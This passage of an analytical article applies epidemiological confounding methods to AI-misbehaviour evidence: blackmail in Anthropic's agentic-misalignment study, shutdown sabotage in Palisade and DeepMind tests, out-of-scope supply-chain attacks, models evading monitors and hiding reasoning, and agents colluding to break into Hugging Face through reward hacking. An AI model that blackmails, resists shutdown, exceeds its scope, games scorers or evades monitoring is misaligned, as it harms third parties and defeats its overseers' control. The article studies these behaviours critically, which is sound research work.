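| A feature shared by every run | The scenario left the model no honest way to reach its goal | No. The feature is equally common in both sets of runs |
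| Misclassified behaviour | An automated grader counted every email that mentioned a secret as blackmail | No. The ratio could be 10 with no real blackmail at all |
| Selective choice of scenarios or transcripts | Researchers tried 200 scenarios and published the only one with any blackmail | No. The averages over all 200 would be 0.3% and 0.03%, which have the same ratio |

The bounding factor shows why a shared feature escapes the calculation. If every run has the feature, its prevalence ratio, RR_EU, is 1, so

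B = 1 × RR_UD / (1 + RR_UD − 1) = 1

A feature present in every run cannot distort the comparison between the two sets of runs, however strongly it affects behaviour. But without it, blackmail might not occur in either set, and researchers who never removed the feature would not find out.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of this research, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at AISI give real examples of the last two kinds. One study reported that models hacked the game when playing chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is hard to interpret innocently. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it may just have played badly.

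One example of selective reporting is the famous story that GPT-4 supposedly tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and lied to the worker about being blind. Many retellings leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. The prompts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much other help the model had. A single story also has no comparison group, so we can't calculate a risk ratio from it.

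### The blackmail study

In *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from different companies the role of Alex, an AI system that reads and sends email at an invented firm. In the main scenario, Alex has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from emails that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and will replace it that afternoon with a model that has different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80.

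When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, so the ratio for Claude Opus 4 is infinite. In the cannabis studies an infinite ratio was a reason to suspect the regression, but this one comes from simple counts of 96 and 0. It also doesn't need a sensitivity analysis. Anthropic chose which runs contained the threat and the conflict, so nothing about the model could have caused both those conditions and the blackmail.

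A second comparison does need one. Sceptics often attribute misbehaviour in tests to evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises it is being tested. Anthropic therefore added a notice to the prompt telling Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Anthropic published for 500 runs.

| What Claude Opus 4 wrote | Runs | Runs with blackmail | Rate |
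|---|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 107 | 59 | 55.1% |
| This is an evaluation | 324 | 21 | 6.5% |
| No verdict | 69 | | |

This part of the experiment is an observational study because nobody assigned what the model would think in each run, just as nobody had assigned people to smoke or not.

The risk ratio is 55.1/6.5, or about 8.5, which is close to the ninefold ratio for smoking and lung cancer. The E-value is

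8.5 + √(8.5 × 7.5) = 16.4 (before rounding the ratio to 8.5)

The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 5.4 to 13.3, and the E-value for the lower limit is about 10. The risk difference is 49 percentage points. Under the difference conditions from the smoking debate, a binary confounder could explain all of that difference only if it were at least 49 points more common in the runs labelled real and raised the rate of blackmail by at least 49 points. At least one of those two figures would also have to reach 70 points, the square root of the risk difference (√0.49 = 0.70).

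### What could a confounder be?

The usual confounders in epidemiology don't apply, because all 500 runs used the same model and the same prompt. The runs differ only because a language model chooses each word partly at random, and an early difference in wording can change what follows. A common cause of the verdict and the blackmail must therefore arise after the run starts, in the text the model writes before its verdict or in the computation behind that text.

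One candidate is how fully the model plays the part of Alex. A run written in character would treat Kyle and the company as real, because they are real to Alex, and might also carry the plot to its dramatic conclusion. A run that begins by examining the prompt from outside would be more likely to notice how contrived it is, and also to behave as the developer would like. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model stays in character in 92% of the runs it labels real and 8% of those it labels an evaluation. Suppose too that it blackmails Kyle in 60% of the runs in character and 2% of the others, whatever the label. The rates would then be

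Labelled real: 0.92 × 60% + 0.08 × 2% = 55.4%

Labelled an evaluation: 0.08 × 60% + 0.92 × 2% = 6.6%

These are almost exactly what Anthropic found, and the verdict has no effect on them.

A gene this closely tied to smoking would be astonishing, but it would be much less surprising if staying in character and calling the situation real nearly always went together, because both are features of one short piece of writing. The other link, a thirtyfold effect on blackmail, is also less extreme than it sounds, because Anthropic's other experiments show how much a few sentences in the prompt can change a model's behaviour.

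| Change in the prompt | Model and behaviour | Lower rate | Higher rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a conflict of goals to the threat of replacement | Claude Opus 4, blackmail | 86% | 96% | 1.1 |
| Leaving out explicit instructions not to do such things | Claude Opus 4, blackmail | 37% | 96% | 2.6 |
| Adding a conflict of goals to the threat | GPT-4.5, blackmail | 6% | 67% | 11 |
| Giving the model the goal of individual autonomy instead of ethical principles | Claude Opus 4, leaking secrets | 2% | 84% | 42 |
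| Adding a conflict of goals to the threat | Claude Sonnet 3.7, blackmail | 1% | 65% | 65 |
| Adding a conflict of goals to the threat | GPT-4.1, blackmail | 0% | 80% | Infinite |

The largest ratios are imprecise, since each rate comes from 100 runs and the lower rates are based on few or no cases. These prompt features are a benchmark, like the measured covariates that epidemiologists compare with an E-value. They cannot be the confounder, because the prompt was the same in all 500 runs. But a model also responds to the sentences it has already written, and those could plausibly influence it about as strongly as sentences in the prompt do. By that standard, an E-value of 16.4 is much less reassuring here than an E-value of 17.5 was for smoking.

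The blackmail might also explain the verdict, rather than the verdict explaining the blackmail. Among runs with a verdict, the model called the situation real in 59 of the 80 with blackmail (74%) and 48 of the 351 without it (14%). A model already likely to threaten Kyle might call the situation real because that fits what it is about to do. The notice asked for the verdict first, but the model may have settled on blackmail before it settled on a verdict. An E-value doesn't cover this possibility, which is the AI counterpart of Fisher's suggestion that a pre-cancerous condition might lead people to smoke.

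A better comparison in the experiment is between runs with the notice and runs without it. Even if the model blackmailed Kyle in all 69 runs that had no verdict, the rate with the notice would be 149 in 500, or 30%. Without the notice, the rate was 86% or 96%, depending on whether the prompt also set up a conflict of goals. Anthropic decided which runs had the notice, so if the rest of the prompt was unchanged, the notice itself reduced blackmail by a factor of at least 2.9. This is good evidence that raising the question of a test affects the model's behaviour, but the notice may have worked by making the model more suspicious, or just by making it deliberate about something other than Kyle.

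Anthropic points out that the high rates in the standard scenario recur only in runs labelled real, and suggests that models may normally assume their situation is real. That is possible, but the rate in runs labelled real was 55%, well below the 86% in the standard scenario.

### Is a stated belief a belief?

The label used so far is a weak measure of what the model "believes". Researchers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, but this may leave out what influenced the answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe studies in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a test question. The hint often changed the answer, but models mentioned it in their chain of thought in only 20% to 30% of cases. (Elsewhere in their paper, they reverse the figure and write that the models failed to mention the hint in 20% to 30% of cases.) Anthropic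 has the same reservation about its own result and says it cannot be sure of any conclusion drawn from the stated verdicts.

Researchers have also found that models can distinguish transcripts of evaluations from those of other conversations better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that a model could do this without knowing when it is being tested itself, just as an image classifier can separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether the computer it runs on is indoors. The distinction is sound, although a model that can classify other transcripts could presumably apply the same cues to its own prompt.

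Stated awareness may be an even worse measure in newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra may be leaving its awareness of tests unstated. This is a guess about one model, but if it is right, sorting runs by what the model writes would be unreliable.

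Errors in the labels could bias the ratio either way. If the model mislabels its belief at random, the groups become mixed and the true ratio is larger than 8.5. The true ratio is smaller if the model is more likely to write "real" when it is going to commit blackmail.

### What the result implies for deployment

Even if believing a situation is real does make Claude Opus 4 more likely to blackmail, 55% is not the rate to expect in real offices. The runs labelled real used the same scenario as all the others, and Anthropic had written that scenario to make honest options look useless. Employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive was out of reach, and Kyle's likely successors shared his views. The prompt also put the affair and the shutdown close together, which Anthropic compares to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a weapon on stage in the first act must go off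 later.

The rate of blackmail in deployment depends mostly on how often such a situation arises. If one office task in a million put a model in this position, and the model then blackmailed someone 55% of the time, there would be about one case in 1.8 million tasks. If the situation arose once in a thousand tasks, there would be about one case in 1,800. Both frequencies are invented, and neither the experiment nor a larger risk ratio would help to choose between them.

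Selection also played a part. Anthropic acknowledges that it repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4. The 96% for Claude Opus 4 therefore comes from a scenario chosen partly because that model behaved badly in it. But Anthropic didn't tune the prompts on other companies' models, and most of those blackmailed Kyle too. This selection cannot easily explain GPT-4.1's 80%, though it does make the scenario unrepresentative of office life for any model.

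Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had seen no evidence of this behaviour in real deployments. Its 2026 follow-up describes four more failures, in which models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts and coached people to disclose confidential information. All four also come from simulations, and Anthropic presents them as early warning signs.

### Two models in the same test

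In September 2026, AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, which reports on simulated security exercises in which models sometimes attacked software outside the permitted scope, for instance by using fake identities to deceive its developers. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity.

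Astra's attack rate is 4.6 times Sol's, which gives an E-value of about 8.7. The uncertainty depends on the number of runs. For example, both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The confidence interval for the ratio would then run from 1.4 to 15, and the E-value for its lower limit would be only 2.2. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, the E-value for the lower limit would be 5.9.

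An E-value of 8.7 is hard to interpret here, because the "exposure" is being one model and not the other. AISI's result directly supports the claim that Astra completes more attacks than Sol in this exercise, apart from chance, since both models faced the same test and there is little left to confound. Confounding is a bigger problem for the claim that Astra is more inclined to ignore its instructions, because the two models differ in many other ways that could matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes changes to Astra's training data, to how its behaviour was graded during training and to its resistance to manipulation, as well as a large increase in its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

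Ability is the most obvious rival explanation, because a model that attempts an attack may fail to complete it. Every Astra run had Astra's greater ability and no Sol run did, so RR_EU is infinite. When one of a confounder's two links is infinite, the other needs only to equal the observed risk ratio, as the derivation of the bounding factor showed. Ability would therefore have to multiply completed attacks by 4.6 to explain the whole difference, and the E-value of 8.7 overstates what is required. Other tests of the same two models suggest how much difference ability can make. The first three rows come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the last from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

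| Test | Astra's success rate | Sol's success rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 94% | 1.1 |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 100% | 85% | 1.2 |
| Long multi-step scenarios | 59% | 27% | 2.2 |
| AISI's hardened company network | 100% of completed runs | 0% | Infinite |

If AISI's exercise resembled the long scenarios, ability would explain a factor of 2.2 and leave a factor of 2.1 that a difference in inclination could explain. If it was as hard as the hardened network, ability could explain the whole gap. The time limit makes efficiency another possible explanation. AISI notes that some attempts ran out of budget before they reached the later stages, and a more efficient model would complete more attacks even if both models started the same number.

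AISI also counted how many runs reached each earlier stage, which is more informative about inclination. Creating a fake identity takes less skill than completing an attack, although models sometimes got stuck at that stage too. AISI reports that Astra took a range of unsanctioned actions at a higher rate than the older models, so the ability to complete an attack is probably not the whole explanation.

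Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval. Someone could reasonably classify an attack after such a reply as a misunderstanding, though the same attack would be plain disobedience from a model that never asked. But Astra treated the reply as approval even in some runs where it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It also occasionally completed attacks after AISI had rewritten the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

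AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. Astra may have attacked because it had noticed the situation was simulated. The blackmail study showed the opposite pattern, with less misbehaviour in runs labelled as tests. A sceptic can use evaluation awareness to explain away bad behaviour in one study and good behaviour in another, so nobody can test the explanation until the sceptic says whether awareness should increase or reduce misbehaviour.

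### Results in the opposite direction

OpenAI's own tests favoured Astra. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes an exercise with difficult or impossible tasks in which Sol exceeded its permitted scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The E-value is therefore infinite, so by ratio alone this is stronger evidence that Astra behaves better than AISI's result is that it behaves worse. Both results can be correct, because the exercises differ and the ratio from one exercise does not account for features that all its runs share. OpenAI built its exercise from the lessons of a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Training that reflected the same lessons might improve behaviour in similar situations but not in AISI's exercise.

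OpenAI also had monitors review simulated work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts of more serious flags as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, a ratio of 0.47 with an E-value of 3.7. But Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. If the monitors caught every serious case by Sol and only 47% of those by Astra, equal behaviour would produce these counts. This would be misclassification, which a search for a confounder with links of 3.7 would not uncover. Socket adds that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, despite its lower total.

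### Do these studies lack controls?

Summerfield and colleagues think that much of the research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that humans don't want, repeats the mistakes of ape language research in the 1960s and 1970s. Psychologists trying to teach apes sign language were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they didn't ask how often such a combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs.

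Summerfield and colleagues complain that AI researchers rely on anecdotes, omit control conditions, lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe results in language that assumes beliefs and intentions. They criticise a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which models told to answer dangerous questions wrongly gave more wrong answers than models told to answer correctly. The study had a control group, but the result is what one would expect if models just follow instructions. They also suggest a control for studies in which a model has two conflicting orders and resists being switched off. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert, mention that another is better, and see whether it wavers in the same way. If it does, the original result may be alarming only because of the story in which the conflict was set.

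The complaint about missing controls is too broad for the blackmail study. Anthropic ran versions without a threat or a conflict of goals, and blackmail disappeared. Those controls are good evidence against the suggestion that models blackmail people whenever they come across a secret. But they were just as contrived as the other runs, so they don't address Summerfield and colleagues' more specific objection that nobody knows whether the behaviour would occur in a less contrived scenario.

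Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several replies, including that an anecdote is enough to show that something can happen, which matters when the worst case is very bad. They answer that a single case may reflect random variation, just as a tennis player can make one wrong line call without being a cheat. This is right about tendencies, but one well-documented case is enough to show that a model is able to do something, and confounding doesn't undermine that conclusion. They accept that capability alone creates a risk, but consider it a different order of risk from a model that misbehaves unprompted.

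Another reply is that AI changes so quickly that waiting for every control could make a study useless. They concede that the analogy with apes fails here, and that releasing rough findings early is sometimes justified, but think researchers have gone too far towards speed. They are less willing to accept that the danger justifies a lower standard of evidence, because adjusting one's reading of the evidence to the stakes encourages groupthink. One can agree with them and still act early, because a government can take precautions against a danger it considers only 10% likely without anyone having to overstate the evidence.

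Events in 2026 answered part of the objection about contrived scenarios. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, there were 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest a model from another company, and the prompt had specified which networks were in scope. The programmer Simon Willison found this "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the filters against cyberattacks. Those conditions were the same in every run, so no ratio from that test could support or undermine his explanation. The incident shows that unsanctioned attacks can reach beyond a simulation, but the agents were still working on a simulated exercise and may have mistaken the real internet for part of it.

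## Which alternative explanations of AI misbehaviour have been tested?

Cornfield's group couldn't change a smoker's genotype and see whether he still got lung cancer, so in 1959 they calculated how strong a hidden cause would need to be to explain the link between smoking and cancer. AI researchers can often change the factor they suspect. For example, they can rewrite one sentence of a prompt, run the same model a thousand times with each version, and compare the results. Because they decide which runs get which version, as in a trial with random assignment, they don't need an E-value. But a new sentence may change more than one thing about how a model treats its task, so the results can still be hard to interpret.

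### Unclear instructions

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models would let people switch them off. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), the group gave each model simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer running the model would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

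Palisade then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down". With this instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run, but three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models had never resisted, even without the instruction.

Critics replied that the instructions conflicted, because Palisade had told the models to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Palisade therefore wrote four clearer prompts, the last of which gave allowing the shutdown priority "over literally any other instruction". Sabotage became less common but remained frequent among OpenAI's models. Codex-mini, a programming model, prevented the shutdown in 47% of the runs in which Palisade had told it to allow one "even if you have not completed the task".

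In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind built a similar test and varied the instructions. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Instructions and timing | Gemini 2.5 Pro (1,000 runs per row) | o3 and o4-mini (500 runs each per row) |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% | |
| Solve the problems, but comply with any shutdown message | 84% | |
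| Complying with a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% | 100% |
| The same priority, but the shutdown will wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% | 100% |
| No stated priority, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% | 100% |

These figures use a strict definition of compliance. Asking for the next problem triggered the shutdown, and any other action at that point counted as a failure, even saving work or looking at a file, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. This difference probably explains why Gemini always complied with Palisade's instruction to allow a shutdown but failed to comply with a similar one in 16% of DeepMind's runs. Even a perfect score doesn't prove resistance never happens, since a true failure rate of up to about 0.3% could easily produce no failures in 1,000 runs, as could a rate of up to about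 0.6% in 500 runs.

Unclear priorities explain almost all of Gemini's failures. The warning alone cut its failure rate from 93% to 16%, and a clear statement of priority cut it to zero. The last row of the table shows that none of the three models resisted after finishing the maths. A model that resisted because it valued its own survival should still have done so, which counts against a strong survival drive in this test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models could still have a mild preference for staying on that clear instructions override.

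Ambiguity is a less complete explanation for OpenAI's models. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own test, those prompts also worked less well than their own. One difference is that the DeepMind prompt told the model to keep asking for problems. Gemini had sometimes treated doing nothing after the shutdown message as the way to comply. That misunderstanding could explain some failures under DeepMind's strict definition, but it doesn't fully explain why a model would sabotage a shutdown.

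Schlatter and colleagues also found that moving the instruction about shutdown into the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, made sabotage more common. This result is harder to reconcile with ambiguity. OpenAI trains its models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so if the models were unsure which instruction took priority, the move should have made sabotage less common. Schlatter and colleagues had no explanation for the increase.

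A reader of their post suggested that reasoning models may behave as if a computer were always grading them, because developers train them on automatically graded tasks. To test this, the reader rewrote the prompt to describe a task that rewarded the model for shutting down after a warning. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. The results for o4-mini and codex-mini may be too favourable, because the reader had refined the wording on those two models but not on o3. If this explanation is right, the models interpreted the instruction correctly but had learned in training to put the task first, which is a different problem from ambiguity, although better wording can fix both.

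### A wish to survive

Palisade also tested the survival explanation by warning the models that if the computer shut down, "you will never run again". Resistance to shutdown increased substantially in every model it tested. DeepMind's prompt included a threat to wipe the model, which had no effect, but the prompt also stated that shutdown took priority. Such threats may therefore increase resistance only when the instructions don't say whether shutdown takes priority.

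The reader who rewrote Palisade's prompt also tried a similar threat. Across four sets of 100 runs, the models avoided shutdown four times with the threat and once without it. If the threat had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about three times in eight. Schlatter and colleagues doubt that their own threat was convincing, and think the models probably recognised it as fiction. These experiments make a general survival drive an unlikely explanation for most of the resistance, but they don't rule out a small effect.

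The remaining disagreement is about what it means when a clearer instruction stops the behaviour. An instruction can stop a behaviour that its absence didn't cause, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. In the comments on the DeepMind post, one critic argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, so a capable agent will tend to resist shutdown whatever its goal is, which researchers call instrumental convergence. On this view, the effect of the clearer prompt shows that current models rank explicit instructions above such reasoning, which may still be there. The critic added that an instruction about shutdown would not stop a model from taking some other unwanted step towards its goal.

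One of the post's authors replied that a goal the user supplies is much less worrying than one the model carries from task to task, because the user can also set limits. This is true when the user knows which limits to set. The experiment tested a danger the researchers had already identified, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim their wording would work elsewhere. They see the original behaviour as evidence that unclear instructions can cause accidents, which is still a serious problem if users can't foresee every conflict.

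*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates two claims that people often conflate: that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future models will resist even when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's results support the first claim. Results from a few models solving school-level maths are weak evidence for the second, and according to the paper, most of Palisade's results for twelve other models could count against widespread resistance.

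### Awareness of being tested

Rajamanoharan and Nanda noticed that Gemini's written reasoning often treated the shutdown message as a trick. They used Gemini to classify the reasoning in runs that failed to comply, and had people check a sample. The idea that the shutdown might be part of the real challenge appeared in 33% of the failures without the advance warning and 89% with it.

Awareness seems at first to have increased, but the numbers of runs suggest something else.

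| Per 1,000 runs | No advance warning | Warning to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to comply | 930 | 160 |
| Failed, and treated the shutdown as a possible part of the challenge | about 307 | about 142 |
| Failed, without that thought | about 623 | about 18 |

The warning removed 97% of the failures in which the model showed no suspicion of a puzzle, but only about half of those in which it did. Conflicting instructions may therefore explain most of the original failures, and suspicion of a puzzle may explain most of those left after the warning. One author compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game might assume the announcement is part of the puzzle.

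To test this idea, we would also need to know how often Gemini suspected a puzzle in the runs where it complied. If that rate were also 89%, suspicion would not be associated with failure. Without that figure, we can't calculate a risk ratio or an E-value. A clear statement of priority also raised compliance to 100%, so any such suspicion did not stop Gemini from following a sufficiently clear instruction.

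A model that knows it is being tested would behave worse in an escape room, but in most safety tests the concern is that this awareness improves behaviour and makes a safety measure look more effective than it is. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. The training cut o3's rate of covert actions from about 13% to 0.4%, but also made the model more aware of being tested.

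Awareness of being tested is not a confounder here, because it is partly a result of the training. But a sceptic can still argue that the training only taught o3 to recognise tests, and Cornfield's algebra applies to that argument. The rate of covert actions fell by a factor of 32.5 (13/0.4). If awareness explains the whole drop, o3 must have failed to notice the test at least 32.5 times as often before the training as after it. Even if o3 missed the test in every run before the training, it would have to recognise the test in at least about 97% of runs afterwards, whether or not it wrote this down. Awareness would also have to cut covert actions by a factor of at least 32.5.

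A smaller change in awareness could explain only part of the fall. Suppose that o3 failed to notice the test in 80% of runs before training and 40% afterwards (both figures are invented), and never acted covertly when it noticed. The rate would then have fallen from 13% to 6.5%. Something else would have to explain the further fall from 6.5% to 0.4%, a factor of 16.

The two rates can't show how much awareness contributed, so researchers have to vary awareness directly. They can edit what a model has written about being in a test and let the model continue from there. They can also strengthen or weaken the internal activity associated with recognising a test, which could affect awareness that the model never puts into words. Either change might disrupt the model in other ways, so a good experiment needs a control, such as an equally large but unrelated change to the model's internal activity.

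Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model's awareness of being tested reduced covert actions and that the absence of this awareness increased them. They therefore could not rule out the alternative explanation that awareness caused part of the improvement. Any improvement that depends on the model noticing a test would disappear in real use when the model thinks nobody is testing it.

### What one real incident can rule out

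Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what OpenAI's agents were trying to do when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Over six days at OpenAI, the three analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

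OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared server, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

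These figures don't give a risk ratio. If the suspected cause is a willingness to break rules to pass a test, we would have to compare agents that had this willingness with agents that didn't, but nobody measured it separately from the attack. We also can't use the agents that never found the message board as a comparison group. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for traces of the board, so they don't show what the tens of thousands of other agents did. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents on the board, but they would be only 3.5% of all the agents if OpenAI had launched 20,000. We can't calculate an E-value from either percentage without the attack rate in a comparison group.

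A single incident can still rule out an explanation that conflicts with what happened. The Hugging Face intrusion rules out the possibility that an automated grader mistook harmless behaviour for an attack, as might happen in a simulation. OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face also disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to those agents.

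Ambiguous instructions don't explain the attack either, though they explained much of what happened in the shutdown tests. The prompt told each agent to use only the specified weakness. Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often recognised they were doing something unintended. They found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

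This evidence depends partly on the reliability of GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that did most of the reading for the investigators even though it had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing other agents' behaviour too charitably, and they could not rule out deception. But a bias towards charitable readings would tend to hide deliberate rule-breaking, so it can't easily explain why Sol found so much of it. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had altered, though the alterations the investigators found were small and obvious.

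Another explanation is that the agents hacked because OpenAI had given them a hacking test with the usual safeguards off. OpenAI describes three earlier incidents that count against this, because none of them happened during a hacking test. On 8 May, an agent couldn't reach the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to break into the shared server to get online. A few days later, another agent needed a protein database file and left a message asking other agents to upload it. A third used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credentials to search for the same file. The July test may explain why the attack went so far, but not why agents would cross such boundaries at all.

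These earlier events also make it hard to dismiss the intrusion as a freak accident. OpenAI attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. An attack on this scale may well have needed all three, but these three had already occurred together in May.

### What did the agents want?

OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. To investigate, the researchers had Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

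| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol judged that about 60 agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and that about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail, and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. In either case the agents were trying to pass a test by improper means. The distinction matters more for prevention, because keeping solutions off the internet would do little to stop an agent that was looking for the scorer.

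A wish to survive is a poor explanation for the attack. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task or end their run early, because the results would help others. An agent whose main aim was to keep running should have refused. A few hesitated when they still had a lot of time left, but one of those went ahead after other agents pressured it.

Obedience to other agents may explain part of the attack. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and an agent that received an assignment on the message board might have treated it like an instruction from a user. But according to the classification, only a quarter of cases involved assignments, and the agents that started the attack can't all have been following another agent. The investigators didn't examine whether the training was responsible.

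### Impossible tasks

The incident does contain one useful comparison, between different tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. If the 93% counts each task once, an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

This ratio has an E-value of about 93, which is very strong evidence that unsolved tasks and the message board were associated. Few features of a task could explain that away. But an unsolved task may be very hard rather than impossible, and the comparison doesn't show whether difficulty or impossibility drove agents to look for help. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, but only 22% had not been solved by any model. Either the estimate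 is too high, or models passed some impossible tasks in an unintended way.

The E-value also doesn't measure whether the agents were willing to break the rules, which is what people most want to know about the incident. Impossible tasks help to explain when agents broke the rules, but they are not an alternative to the claim that the agents were willing to, because an agent could have reported that its task was impossible and stopped. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered reporting the other agents' conduct to a human, and none that tried.

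OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI set these budgets, whereas smokers chose how much to smoke, so the extra reasoning probably contributed to the agents' joining. It may only have given them more time to come across the board, without making them more inclined to misuse it.

OpenAI attributes that inclination to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reports that out-of-bounds probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. This increase fits the explanation well, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison with a model trained without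 those rewards would be. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the explanation depends on OpenAI's own analysis.

After the incident, OpenAI did run a controlled comparison. It created a new test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of an OpenAI product, instead of the simpler prompts used in research. (The report calls the product ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another.)

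OpenAI chose the conditions itself, so confounding is not the main concern. The result suggests that the bare research setting contributed a great deal to the behaviour. But OpenAI says only that the rate "can" fall this far, and doesn't give the number of runs or the original rate. It also changed the prompt and the software together, so it is unclear which one helped. After the incident, OpenAI had withdrawn the research model even from its own researchers, so the new test may have measured the effect on a different model from the one that did most of the hacking.
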